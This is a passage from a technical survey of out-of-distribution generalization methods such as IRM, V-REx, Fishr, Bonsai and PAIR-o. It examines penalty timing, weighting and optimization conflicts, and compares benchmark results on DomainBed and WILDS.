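| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

The weighting contributes little on FMoW, where averaging all the classifiers equally already gives about 3.0 of the 3.5 points by which LADDER beats pooled training. On iWildCam, the weighting adds 17 points of accuracy over equal averaging. The larger gain fits the theory, because iWildCam's camera sites differ far more than FMoW's years do.

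But LADDER also uses unlabeled images from the test sites and information about which camera took each one, while pooled training, IRM and EQRM classify each image on its own. ARM-CML, an earlier method that adapts to a group of unlabeled images, is the fairer comparison. LADDER's accuracy is 7.6 points higher than ARM-CML's but its macro F1 is 3.1 points lower, so some of the accuracy gain probably comes from favoring species common at similar sites.

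LADDER also can't extrapolate. Its weights are never negative, so if the coefficient in the regression example rose to 3, the closest it could get would be 2. Jiang and colleagues leave methods that go beyond such averages to future work. Their experiments don't include V-REx, IGA or Fishr. Of the methods they tested, RDM (risk distribution matching) is the most similar to V-REx. It reached 47.2% accuracy on FMoW and 39.4% on iWildCam.

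## Conflicts between the penalty and the training loss

A penalty can fail because the best model by its objective is a bad one, as happens to V-REx when some environments have noisier labels. It can also fail because training never reaches the model that the objective favors. Much of the evidence for the second explanation comes from the timing of the penalty. Most Colored MNIST experiments inherited a schedule from the IRM paper, in which the penalty weight stays small until about epoch 190 and then jumps to a very high value. Until the jump, the network learns almost as it would under pooled training. (The warm-up period in Fishr serves the same purpose.)

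*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes a similar jump in its experiments on company data. The penalty weight was 1 for the first 1,000 steps. The researchers then multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.0001 and left the penalty unchanged, which raised the penalty's relative weight to 10,000 without making the gradients explode.

### Too early and too late

Krueger and colleagues tried the jump at different epochs on Colored MNIST and found that accuracy depended heavily on the epoch. If the penalty came before the network had learned any predictive features, it pushed the network toward a constant prediction. If it came after the network had memorized the training images, it had little effect. A jump after about 100 epochs worked best, and an exponential schedule did significantly worse than a sudden jump.

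Applying the IRMv1 penalty early in training can stop a network from learning, even when there is no spurious feature to remove. Suppose the network sees only the digit's shape. Its score is b for one label and −b for the other, and p is the probability it gives to the label that matches the shape. The derivative that IRMv1 squares is then b · (p − 0.75). This is zero at the correct answer, p = 0.75, but also at b = 0, where the network always answers 50–50. Between these two points the squared derivative rises to about 0.004. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the penalty therefore rises to about 41, while moving from 50–50 to the correct answer lowers the cross-entropy loss only from 0.69 to 0.56. Training that starts at b = 0 gets stuck at p = 0.50005. Any penalty weight above about 16 also stops training from b = 0 before it reaches the correct answer.

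V-REx has no hill in this example, because the shape rule has the same risk in both environments. It still fails when the penalty is strong from the start. Zhang and colleagues trained nine methods on Colored MNIST from random weights, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA, Fish and Fishr. None learned the task at any of five penalty strengths, even though the researchers used test accuracy to choose the strength and the stopping point. One possible reason V-REx fails is that hidden units in an untrained network respond to color and shape together. Strengthening such a unit makes the risks differ between environments, and the penalty then pushes them back together.

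A penalty applied late in training may be too small to stop a network from relying on color. A network that relies on color and predicts with 85% confidence has cross-entropy risks of 0.34 and 0.51 in the two training environments, so the V-REx penalty at a weight of 10,000 is about 75. If the network has memorized almost every label and its risks are 0.001 and 0.002, the penalty at the same weight is 0.0025, but the network may still use color on new images. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that training on the pooled data without either penalty eventually brings both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties close to zero.

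Krueger and colleagues suggest timing the jump in penalty weight by the start of memorization, which can be detected without test data. Memorization is easy to spot in Colored MNIST because neither color nor shape allows an accuracy above 85%. The jump worked best when training accuracy began to rise above accuracy on validation images in which color agreed with the label equally often on average. By then, the network trained on pooled data had long relied on color, but its accuracy on grayscale images was still improving, so it had continued to learn about shape. The rule is sensible, but they based it on Colored MNIST runs and left testing it on another task to future work.

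### Raising the weight on PACS

The size of the penalty matters as well as its timing. Xie and colleagues varied the weight on PACS. They trained on three of the four environments and recorded the lowest accuracy across all four, taking the best value from 5,000 training steps and averaging over ten runs. These are the 2020 results, in percent:

| Method | Weight | Art paintings held out | Average over the four held-out environments |
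| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | none | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| IRM | 1 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| IRM | 10 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| IRM | 100 | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| V-REx | 1 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| V-REx | 10 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| V-REx | 100 | 84.2 | 84.3 |

The method of Xie and colleagues, which penalizes the standard deviation of the risks, also fell, from 87.7% to 84.4% with art paintings held out. At a weight of 1, all the penalties are within about a point of pooled training, which is less than the typical variation between runs. At higher weights, IRM loses far more than V-REx. This makes V-REx easier to tune here, but it doesn't make it the better objective, because the two penalties have different scales.

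These figures use the best step of each run, so a strong penalty made the models worse throughout training, not just at the step where training stopped. Colored MNIST experiments, by contrast, commonly use weights of 10,000 or more, so a weight that works there is a poor guide for photographs.

### Penalties that are also too weak

A high penalty weight doesn't guarantee that a network will avoid relying on spurious features. Zhang and colleagues started six methods from a network that already solved Colored MNIST correctly because it had been trained on images without the color feature. They then continued training on the colored images, using the highest penalty weight in each method's search range. Test accuracy fell as the networks began to rely on color.

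Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drift may occur because the constraints have spurious solutions or because the penalties are too weak to enforce them. For V-REx, a finite weight leaves some reliance on color, but at the weight of 100,000 used here, that reliance affects well under 0.1% of images, according to the earlier calculation with error rates. Something else must therefore cause most of the drift. Memorization is a likely candidate because it lowers the risks in both environments and also weakens the penalty.

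### What the network learns before the penalty

If a penalty mostly selects among features the network already has, the pooled phase determines which features it can choose from. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for a small two-layer convolutional network. Each input contains an invariant feature, a spurious feature and random noise, and the two features are as reliable as those in Colored MNIST.

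Under pooled training, the network learns both features at once, but the spurious one grows faster at every step if it is more reliable on average. At the first step from small weights, the gradient for each feature is proportional to how much more often the feature agrees with the label than disagrees. This difference is 85% − 15% = 70% for color and 75% − 25% = 50% for shape, so shape makes steady progress even while color dominates the predictions. Chen and colleagues conclude from a second theorem, about training with IRMv1 from the start, that IRMv1 can't learn new features.

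Their theory implies that a longer pooled phase should help, because the invariant feature keeps improving. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, however, too many pooled epochs could lower final accuracy by more than 20 points, with no consistent pattern across methods. The difference may arise because the theorem assumes plenty of training data, which limits memorization.

### Rich feature construction

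The response of Zhang and colleagues is to collect a wide range of features before applying any penalty. Their algorithm, nicknamed Bonsai, works in five steps:

1. Train a network on the pooled data, and stop before it overfits.
2. Split the training examples into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch to minimize the higher of the two groups' losses. Further rounds add more groups in the same way.
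4. Train a single network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a shared representation and a separate linear layer for each.
5. Apply V-REx, IRMv1 or another method to this representation, either updating it or keeping it frozen.

On Colored MNIST, the first network learns color, so it is right on the group of examples whose color matches the label and wrong on the group whose color doesn't. The shape rule is wrong on 25% of each group. The second network therefore has to use shape, and the combined representation contains both features.

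These are the test accuracies from 2022, in percent. A network that never saw color reached 72.1%.

| Method | Random start | Pooled training first | Bonsai features | Bonsai features, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| No penalty | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

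The last column is good evidence that optimization was the problem on this task. With the features fixed, four quite different penalties reach accuracies within a point of each other and about two points below that of the network trained on images without color. A penalty is still necessary, since accuracy is low without one. Zhang and colleagues tuned all of these results on test data, but they point out that this favors ordinary pretraining, whose outcome depends most on the number of epochs.

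Bonsai doesn't require the second feature it finds to be the right one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape is more reliable than color. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features reached 84.0% accuracy. A competing method designed to find the second-easiest feature fell to 51.0%, from 70.9% on the original task.

The penalty made little difference on the hospital scans of Camelyon17. The researchers tuned on one hospital and tested on another. With two rounds of Bonsai and frozen features, accuracy was 78.6% without a penalty, 79.1% with IRMv1 and 79.5% with V-REx, each plus or minus two or three points. Ordinary pooled training reached 70.2% (±8.7). The gain over pooled training came from the features, and results also varied much less between runs and penalty weights. A third round of feature discovery lowered accuracy to between 73% and 76%, because the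 new features were weaker and shared the same limited representation.

Penalties applied to frozen features from pooled training reached only about 70% on Camelyon17. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that pooled training already learns good enough features. However, *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, the work behind that claim, retrained the last layer with labels from the test environment, and this experiment did not. So the pooled features could contain the information needed to make predictions at the new hospital, but in a form that a last layer trained on other hospitals doesn't use.

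Feature augmented training (FeAT), from Chen and colleagues, is similar but keeps training one network instead of building several and merging them. After each round, the examples the network gets wrong form an "augmentation" set, and those it gets right form a "retention" set. The next round minimizes the highest loss among the augmentation sets while keeping the losses on the retention sets low, so that the network retains the features it has already learned. The rounds end when the network learns no new predictive features. Chen and colleagues report that FeAT improved various penalty methods on Colored MNIST and six WILDS datasets.

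### Why a fixed weight can fail

Another approach keeps the features but changes how training combines the losses. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* treats the average risk and the penalties as separate objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The losses of all such models form the Pareto front.

The paper measured the angle between the gradient of the average risk and the gradients of several penalties after the pooled phase, and found that the penalty gradients generally conflict with the risk gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, the average risk has the gradient (1, 1), and the penalty has the gradient (−3, 1). Their inner product is −2, so a small step against either gradient alone increases the other objective. With a penalty weight λ, the combined gradient is (1 − 3λ, 1 + λ). A small step against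 it lowers the average risk only if λ is below 1, and the penalty only if λ is above 0.2.

A fixed λ of 0.5 improves both objectives at this point. But if the penalty's gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length, the weights that improve both objectives range from 2 to 10. This range doesn't overlap with the earlier one, so no fixed weight improves both objectives at both points.

Even perfect optimization of a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Take three models with these losses:

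| Model | Average risk | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. B has a lower weighted sum than A only if λ exceeds 1.25, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.5, so no value of λ selects B. This happens wherever the Pareto front isn't convex.

### Pareto invariant risk minimization

A better optimizer can't help if the correct model isn't on the Pareto front at all. The paper's example is a two-bit problem in which the invariant feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The spurious feature disagrees 11% of the time in one training environment and 40% in the other. With half the squared error as the loss, two predictors compare as follows:

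| Predictor | Size of its output when the features agree, disagree | Risks | Average risk | IRMv1 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant feature only | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.180, 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Both features | 0.96, 0.29 | 0.121, 0.217 | 0.169 | 0 |

The second predictor has the same penalty and a lower average risk, so minimizing the IRMv1 objective selects it at every penalty weight. More environments wouldn't rule it out, because the derivative inside the penalty is a linear function of how often the spurious feature disagrees with the label. That derivative is zero at both 11% and 40%, so it is zero at every other rate too.

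The V-REx penalty distinguishes the two predictors because only the invariant one has equal risks across environments. Adding the penalty as a third objective puts the invariant predictor back on the Pareto front, and the paper proves that the combination recovers the right solution in every two-bit problem of this kind. V-REx alone would be enough in theory, but the paper keeps IRMv1 because the variance of the risks shrinks quickly as the training environments become more similar. In Colored MNIST, cutting the difference in color agreement between environments from 10 percentage points to 2 divides the variance of the color rule's risk by 25.

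The optimizer, PAIR-o, has two phases. The first is ordinary pooled training. In the second, the user gives each objective a preference number instead of a fixed weight, and training aims to make preference times loss equal for all of them. Each step does the following:

1. Compute the average risk and both penalties, along with their gradients. Using the gradients of the final classifier alone saves memory and worked as well in tests on Colored MNIST.
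2. Measure how far the products of preference and loss are from being equal, and find the direction that would even them out.
3. Choose nonnegative weights for the gradients, adding up to 1, so that the combined step follows this direction as closely as possible. The step must not increase the objective that is furthest above its target.
4. Update the model, and choose new weights at the next step.

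The usual preferences were 1 for the average risk, 10¹⁰ for IRMv1 and 10¹² for V-REx. With an average risk of 0.5, exact balance would require the variance of the risks across environments to be 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is unrealistic for noisy data, so these preferences in effect give the penalties priority.

The 2022 results are below. "Fixed weights" means both penalties are combined in an ordinary weighted sum. In the modified Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label more reliably than color does. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells.

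| Dataset and measure | Pooled training | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fixed weights | PAIR-o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 67.3 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Modified Colored MNIST | 73.3 | 76.8 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
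| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

PAIR-o beats fixed weights in every row, but usually by only one to three points. Its lead over V-REx alone on the two Colored MNIST tasks is within the error margins. On RxRx1, it scores far above the single penalties but still below pooled training. PAIR-o froze the features after the pooled phase on RxRx1 and iWildCam, which could explain much of its lead over the single penalties on RxRx1, since freezing limits the damage a penalty can do.

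The more practical benefit of PAIR-o is that it is easier to tune. On the modified Colored MNIST, an exhaustive search over pretraining epochs and both penalty weights produced no better result than PAIR-o, which also worked well across a range of preferences.

The paper applies the same idea to choosing among trained models. Validation accuracy from the training environments favors models that rely on color, so the selection rule, PAIR-s, also uses the penalties:

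1. Within each run, skip the early steps and pick the one with the best combined score for average risk and penalties.
2. Discard runs whose validation accuracy at that step is below a cutoff.
3. From the remaining runs, choose the one with the best combined score.

On Colored MNIST, this raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2% for IRMv1 and to 22.6% for Fishr, which is still far worse than guessing. On PACS and the camera-trap images, results in the worst environment improved by 0 to about 3 points. According to the paper, small batches give noisy estimates of the losses, which makes the score less reliable.

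### Pareto optimal gradient matching

Do and colleagues apply Pareto optimality to a different conflict, between the environments themselves. Their objection to Fish is that it visits the environments one after another, so that its steps swing toward whichever it is visiting. Their 2025 method, POGM, looks for a step that benefits all of them:

1. Copy the current weights once per environment, and train each copy on its own environment for a few steps. The resulting movements are h₁, …, hₘ.
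2. Average them to get h̄, approximately the step that pooled training would take.
3. Among all steps within a set distance of h̄, find the one whose smallest inner product with any hₑ is as large as possible.
4. Move the original weights by that step, and repeat.

Suppose h₁ = (2, 0) and h₂ = (−1, 1). Their average h̄ is (0.5, 0.5), and its inner products with h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0, so to a first approximation the average step helps only environment 1. If the allowed distance from h̄ is half the length of h̄, the best step is (0.25, 0.75), whose inner products with h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5. If the allowed distance is zero, the method reduces to pooled training.

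Staying close to the pooled step limits how much the search for agreement can interfere with reducing the training loss. The method also avoids computing second derivatives and comparing every pair of environments. But its theoretical guarantee covers only test environments that are mixtures of the training ones, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse when the test environment is far from the training environments.

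On seven DomainBed datasets, with validation data from the test environment, POGM averaged 71.7% accuracy, Fishr 70.8%, Fish 69.1% and pooled training 68.7%. On PACS, which includes photographs and drawings, POGM reached 88.4% and pooled training 86.7%. On Colored MNIST, POGM reached 66.3%, behind V-REx at 67.0% and Fishr at 68.8%. Do and colleagues also compared different settings of POGM, this time tuning on the training environments. Its overall average was then between 64.6% and 66.9%, and its accuracy on Colored MNIST was only about 51%. Like the AND-mask, POGM seeks agreement between training environments, and this doesn't remove color because color helps in both of them.

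## Head-to-head results on shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced the winning method, and many of those papers tuned on test data, so it is hard to tell whether penalties beat pooled training in a fair test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to find out. Until then, researchers had used different datasets, networks and data augmentation, and some did not say how they chose their hyperparameters.

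### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Ramé and colleagues list their sizes:

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | Three levels of color agreement | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six rotation angles | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
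| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

Every method goes through the same steps on each dataset:

1. Hide one environment, and split the images of every environment 80–20.
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings. Train a network with each one, using the larger part of every visible environment.
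3. Choose one of the 20 networks with the help of the smaller parts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the larger part of the hidden environment.
5. Repeat with each environment hidden in turn, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error margins include random variation from the hyperparameter search. They trained 45,900 networks in total. They used a ResNet-50 with data augmentation for all datasets except the two MNIST ones, for which they used a smaller network.

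DomainBed offers three rules for step 3:

- Training-domain selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on validation images from the visible environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out selection hides each visible environment in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the one left out. It keeps the setting with the best average and retrains on all the visible environments.
- Test-domain selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on validation images from the hidden environment.

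Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider test-domain selection a valid way to benchmark, because it uses data from an environment that is supposed to be unknown. They include it but limit each method to 20 evaluations on that environment, one per hyperparameter setting, using only the final network of each run. They also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, because choosing hyperparameters requires assumptions about the test data just as training does.

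### The original finding

The first version of DomainBed compared pooled training with eight other methods, not including V-REx. None of the eight beat pooled training's average by more than one point under any selection rule. With training-domain selection, pooled training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. CORAL, which matches feature covariances across environments, averaged 67.2%.

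With test-domain selection, IRM averaged 69.2%, slightly ahead of pooled training at 68.9%. This lead was entirely due to Colored MNIST, where IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. Over the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind.

Pooled training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for four of the datasets. On PACS, for instance, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the previous best method. This comparison is weaker evidence, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that competing methods might also improve with a larger network, stronger augmentation and more careful tuning.

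### Nine methods compared

By 2022, DomainBed covered many more penalties. The table shows the accuracies, in percent, that Ramé and colleagues reported with test-domain selection. Rotated MNIST counts toward both averages but has no column, because all nine methods scored between 97.4% and 98.0% on it.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven | Average without Colored MNIST |
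| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 57.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 | 70.5 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 61.1 | 77.4 | 87.1 | 66.2 | 52.4 | 33.4 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 49.8 | 37.9 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
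| SAND-mask | 62.3 | 76.2 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 41.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 |

Fishr leads pooled training by 2.1 points on average, and about 1.6 of those points come from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, its lead falls to 0.6 points, and CORAL is the only other method in the table that still beats pooled training. CORAL doesn't use labels and gains almost nothing on Colored MNIST.

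Fishr is the only method that beats pooled training on all five datasets outside the MNIST family, as Ramé and colleagues emphasize, but CORAL falls short only on Terra Incognita, by 0.2 points, which is within the error margin. Fishr's gains exceed the standard errors on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, and they don't seem to depend on the range searched for the penalty weight. When the researchers raised the top of that range tenfold, the average changed only from 70.8% to 70.7%. Adding IGA's penalty on average gradients to Fishr raised accuracy on Colored MNIST to 70.7% but made almost no difference on Office-Home.

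On DomainNet, V-REx scores 30.1%, compared with 41.3% for pooled training. This gap lowers V-REx's average by 1.6 points, more than the 1.3 points it gains from Colored MNIST. On the other five datasets, the two methods are within two points of each other.

V-REx likely does badly on DomainNet in part because some styles are harder to classify than others, so equal risks would require a model to do worse on the easy ones. The search may also have been too short. With a penalty weight near zero, V-REx reduces to pooled training, so a lucky draw of settings should have come close to pooled training's 41.3%. The standard error on DomainNet is 3.7 points for V-REx and 5.1 for IRM, compared with 0.1 for pooled training, which suggests that their results depended heavily on which settings the search drew. A user would have to do the same search, so it seems fair to count this sensitivity against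 the methods. Group DRO also does badly on DomainNet, but its standard error is only 0.3 points, so luck is a less plausible explanation.

### Colored MNIST, one environment at a time

The DomainBed score for Colored MNIST averages three quite different tests, and only one of them is the familiar one in which color reverses. Ramé and colleagues report the results separately. Each environment's name below is the rate at which color agrees with the label there:

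| Hidden environment | Average color agreement in training | Pooled, test-domain selection | V-REx, test-domain selection | Pooled, training-domain selection | V-REx, training-domain selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45% | 71.8 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 72.9 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 10% | 85% | 28.7 | 55.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Average | | 57.8 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 |

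When the 90% or 80% environment is held out, the training data include the environment with reversed colors. Color then agrees with the label about half the time overall, so it is nearly useless for prediction, and a model trained on the pooled data learns to use shape even without a penalty. Both methods come close to 75% accuracy, the maximum for a rule based on shape.

Nearly all of V-REx's advantage therefore comes from the bottom environment, where test-domain selection gives it 55.2%, barely better than guessing. V-REx had reached 68.7% on the same kind of test with the schedule from the IRM paper, so none of the 20 random settings worked as well as that schedule.

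The advantage disappears with training-domain selection. V-REx gets 10.2% in the reversed environment, which is what the color-only rule would get. The validation images come from environments where color is the better predictor, so this selection method picks a network that uses color even if one of the 20 is better. In the earliest V-REx runs on DomainBed, from 2020, V-REx scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST with training-domain selection, barely above the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported for pooled training.

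Leave-one-domain-out selection doesn't solve the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that it lowered pooled training's score on Colored MNIST from 52.0% to 34.2%, and IRM's from 51.8% to 36.3%. With only two visible environments, leaving one out means training on a single environment, where the variance of the risks is always zero. This rule therefore can't tune a penalty like V-REx's.

### Results with training-domain selection

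These are the results for all nine methods when the hidden environment plays no part in selection, again from Ramé and colleagues:

| Method | Colored MNIST | DomainNet | Average of seven | Average without Colored MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled training | 51.5 | 40.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 33.9 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 33.3 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 33.6 | 65.6 | 67.9 |
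| AND-mask | 51.3 | 37.2 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| SAND-mask | 51.8 | 32.1 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Fish | 51.6 | 42.7 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| Fishr | 52.0 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 | 70.1 |

Fishr's lead over pooled training shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.5 when tuning doesn't use labeled data from the test environment. On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, its lead is 0.6 points with or without those labels. So Fishr seems to offer a small benefit on ordinary images, while its large benefit on Colored MNIST requires the labels. Without them, CORAL has the highest average, about a point above pooled training when Colored MNIST is excluded. V-REx, IRM, group DRO and both masks are behind pooled training.

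Oddly, V-REx and IRM do better on DomainNet when models are selected without access to the test environment than with it. This may be because selection using the test environment has to take the final network of each run and can't pick an earlier one from before the penalty hurt accuracy.

Ramé and colleagues prefer test-domain selection for three reasons. Training-domain selection can reject an invariant model because a spurious feature predicts better in training. Many models perform equally well in the training environments but differently elsewhere, and choosing among them by training accuracy favors weak penalties. They also think that a real user would label a few examples from the new environment before relying on a model.

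The last argument is weaker than it seems, because a user with labeled examples from the new environment could train on them as well as use them to select a model. Retraining only the last layer with such labels, as in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, raised accuracy far more than any penalty in the tables here. Test-domain selection is useful for finding out whether a method can produce a good model at all, but a practical case for penalties would need to compare them with methods that train on the same labels.

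### The WILDS baselines

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets, including text, molecules and computer code, with shifts that occur in real applications. Models trained on pooled data were much less accurate under the shift on all ten. On Camelyon17, for example, accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one.

Most WILDS datasets come with a validation set that has its own shift, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Koh and colleagues used these sets to choose penalty weights and stopping points. Test results were as good as or better than when they used validation data from the training environments. They suggest that leaving out environments for validation may have worked less well in DomainBed because each of its datasets has only a few, very different environments.

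They compared pooled training with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. Higher is better throughout:

| Dataset and environments | Measure | Pooled training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam, cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, hospitals | Accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, laboratory batches | Accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
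| OGB-MolPCBA, molecular scaffolds | Average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, places and times | Accuracy | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, demographic groups | Worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, years and regions | Worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, countries | Worst correlation, urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, reviewers | 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
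| Py150, code repositories | Accuracy | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The three methods beat pooled training in only four of the 28 comparisons, and three of those wins are on CivilComments. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM there to sampling the minority groups more often in their implementation, not to the penalties. Group DRO's gain is more convincing because all the groups in the CivilComments test data also appear in training, which is the situation its guarantee covers. Even so, Group DRO's 70.0% is far below the 92.2% that pooled training averaged over all comments.

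Some of the losses are noise. On Camelyon17, results varied by six to eight points between runs. But IRM's collapse on RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA is much larger than the variation between runs. Part of the explanation may be that OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average, which makes any statistic the penalty computes for a single scaffold very unreliable.

The WILDS baselines did not include V-REx, but *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a similar pattern for it, with a gain on CivilComments and losses on three other datasets.

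### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent tables repeat results from old runs, so they add no new evidence about those methods. In 2025, Do and colleagues compared their method, POGM, with earlier ones, and their figures for pooled training, V-REx, Fish, Fishr and both masks match those from 2022 to the decimal. Their table may also mix selection rules. It gives EQRM, the quantile method, 47.8% on Terra Incognita, which is typical of training-domain selection, while most methods in the table score above 50%. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes its baselines for pooled training, IRM, group DRO and CORAL from DomainBed's 2021 results.

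New runs are more informative. Two 2026 studies discussed earlier compared these methods with pooled training. With CLIP, Fish was less than a point ahead (Ballas and Diou). On iWildCam, IRM and EQRM were less accurate than pooled training (Jiang and colleagues).

*Moment Alignment*, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to an independent check on Fishr, and its results agree well with the original ones. Over five DomainBed datasets with test-domain selection, Fishr's lead over pooled training averages 2.0 points, of which 1.5 come from Colored MNIST. On the other four datasets, its lead averages 0.7 points. CORAL did not keep its earlier advantage, reaching 33.6% accuracy on Terra Incognita against 36.5% for pooled training. On PACS, pooled training reached 80.2% with the paper's small vision transformer and 86.7% in the older runs with a ResNet-50, so the transformer was not a stronger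 starting point.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports these average accuracies with a ResNet-18, in percent:

| Dataset | Pooled training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| Office-Home | 56.5 | 56.1 |

V-REx showed no consistent improvement over pooled training either. The paper's own method, which isn't tied to one fixed kind of invariance, gained two to four points on average. But the models in the main comparison were weak, which may have left more room for a new objective to improve them. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 and held out the PACS photographs, pooled training scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the new method 95.0%.

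Better pretraining has left little room for improvement on PACS. Zhu and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 98.6% in 2025 without a penalty, using features from a large pretrained model and a short description of each style, such as "a pencil sketch". The descriptions also tended to help less as the models got larger. A method that adds half a point to a ResNet-50 could easily have no measurable effect when accuracy is already this high.

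The clearest recent claim in favor of penalties comes from medical imaging. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports significant improvements over pooled training for both IRM and V-REx on eye-disease images. Its own method builds on IRM, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in IRM would carry more weight. The penalties are also still used as baselines outside imaging. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotional states from phone and wearable data, includes IRM, V-REx and group DRO, all with the same small network so that differences mainly reflect the training objective.

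For language models, Cheng, Dai and Sun reported the gains described earlier for their own gradient mask, and Panaganti and colleagues reported those for their own version of group DRO. Both teams also constructed the groups themselves.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies robust optimization to training from human feedback, in which a reward model scores a language model's answers. It also describes several other approaches to robustness, including training several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging them into one. Researchers who tried this found that the averaged model did better on unfamiliar data than an ensemble that combined the separate models' predictions.

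## Whether the benchmarks contain the shift that penalties target

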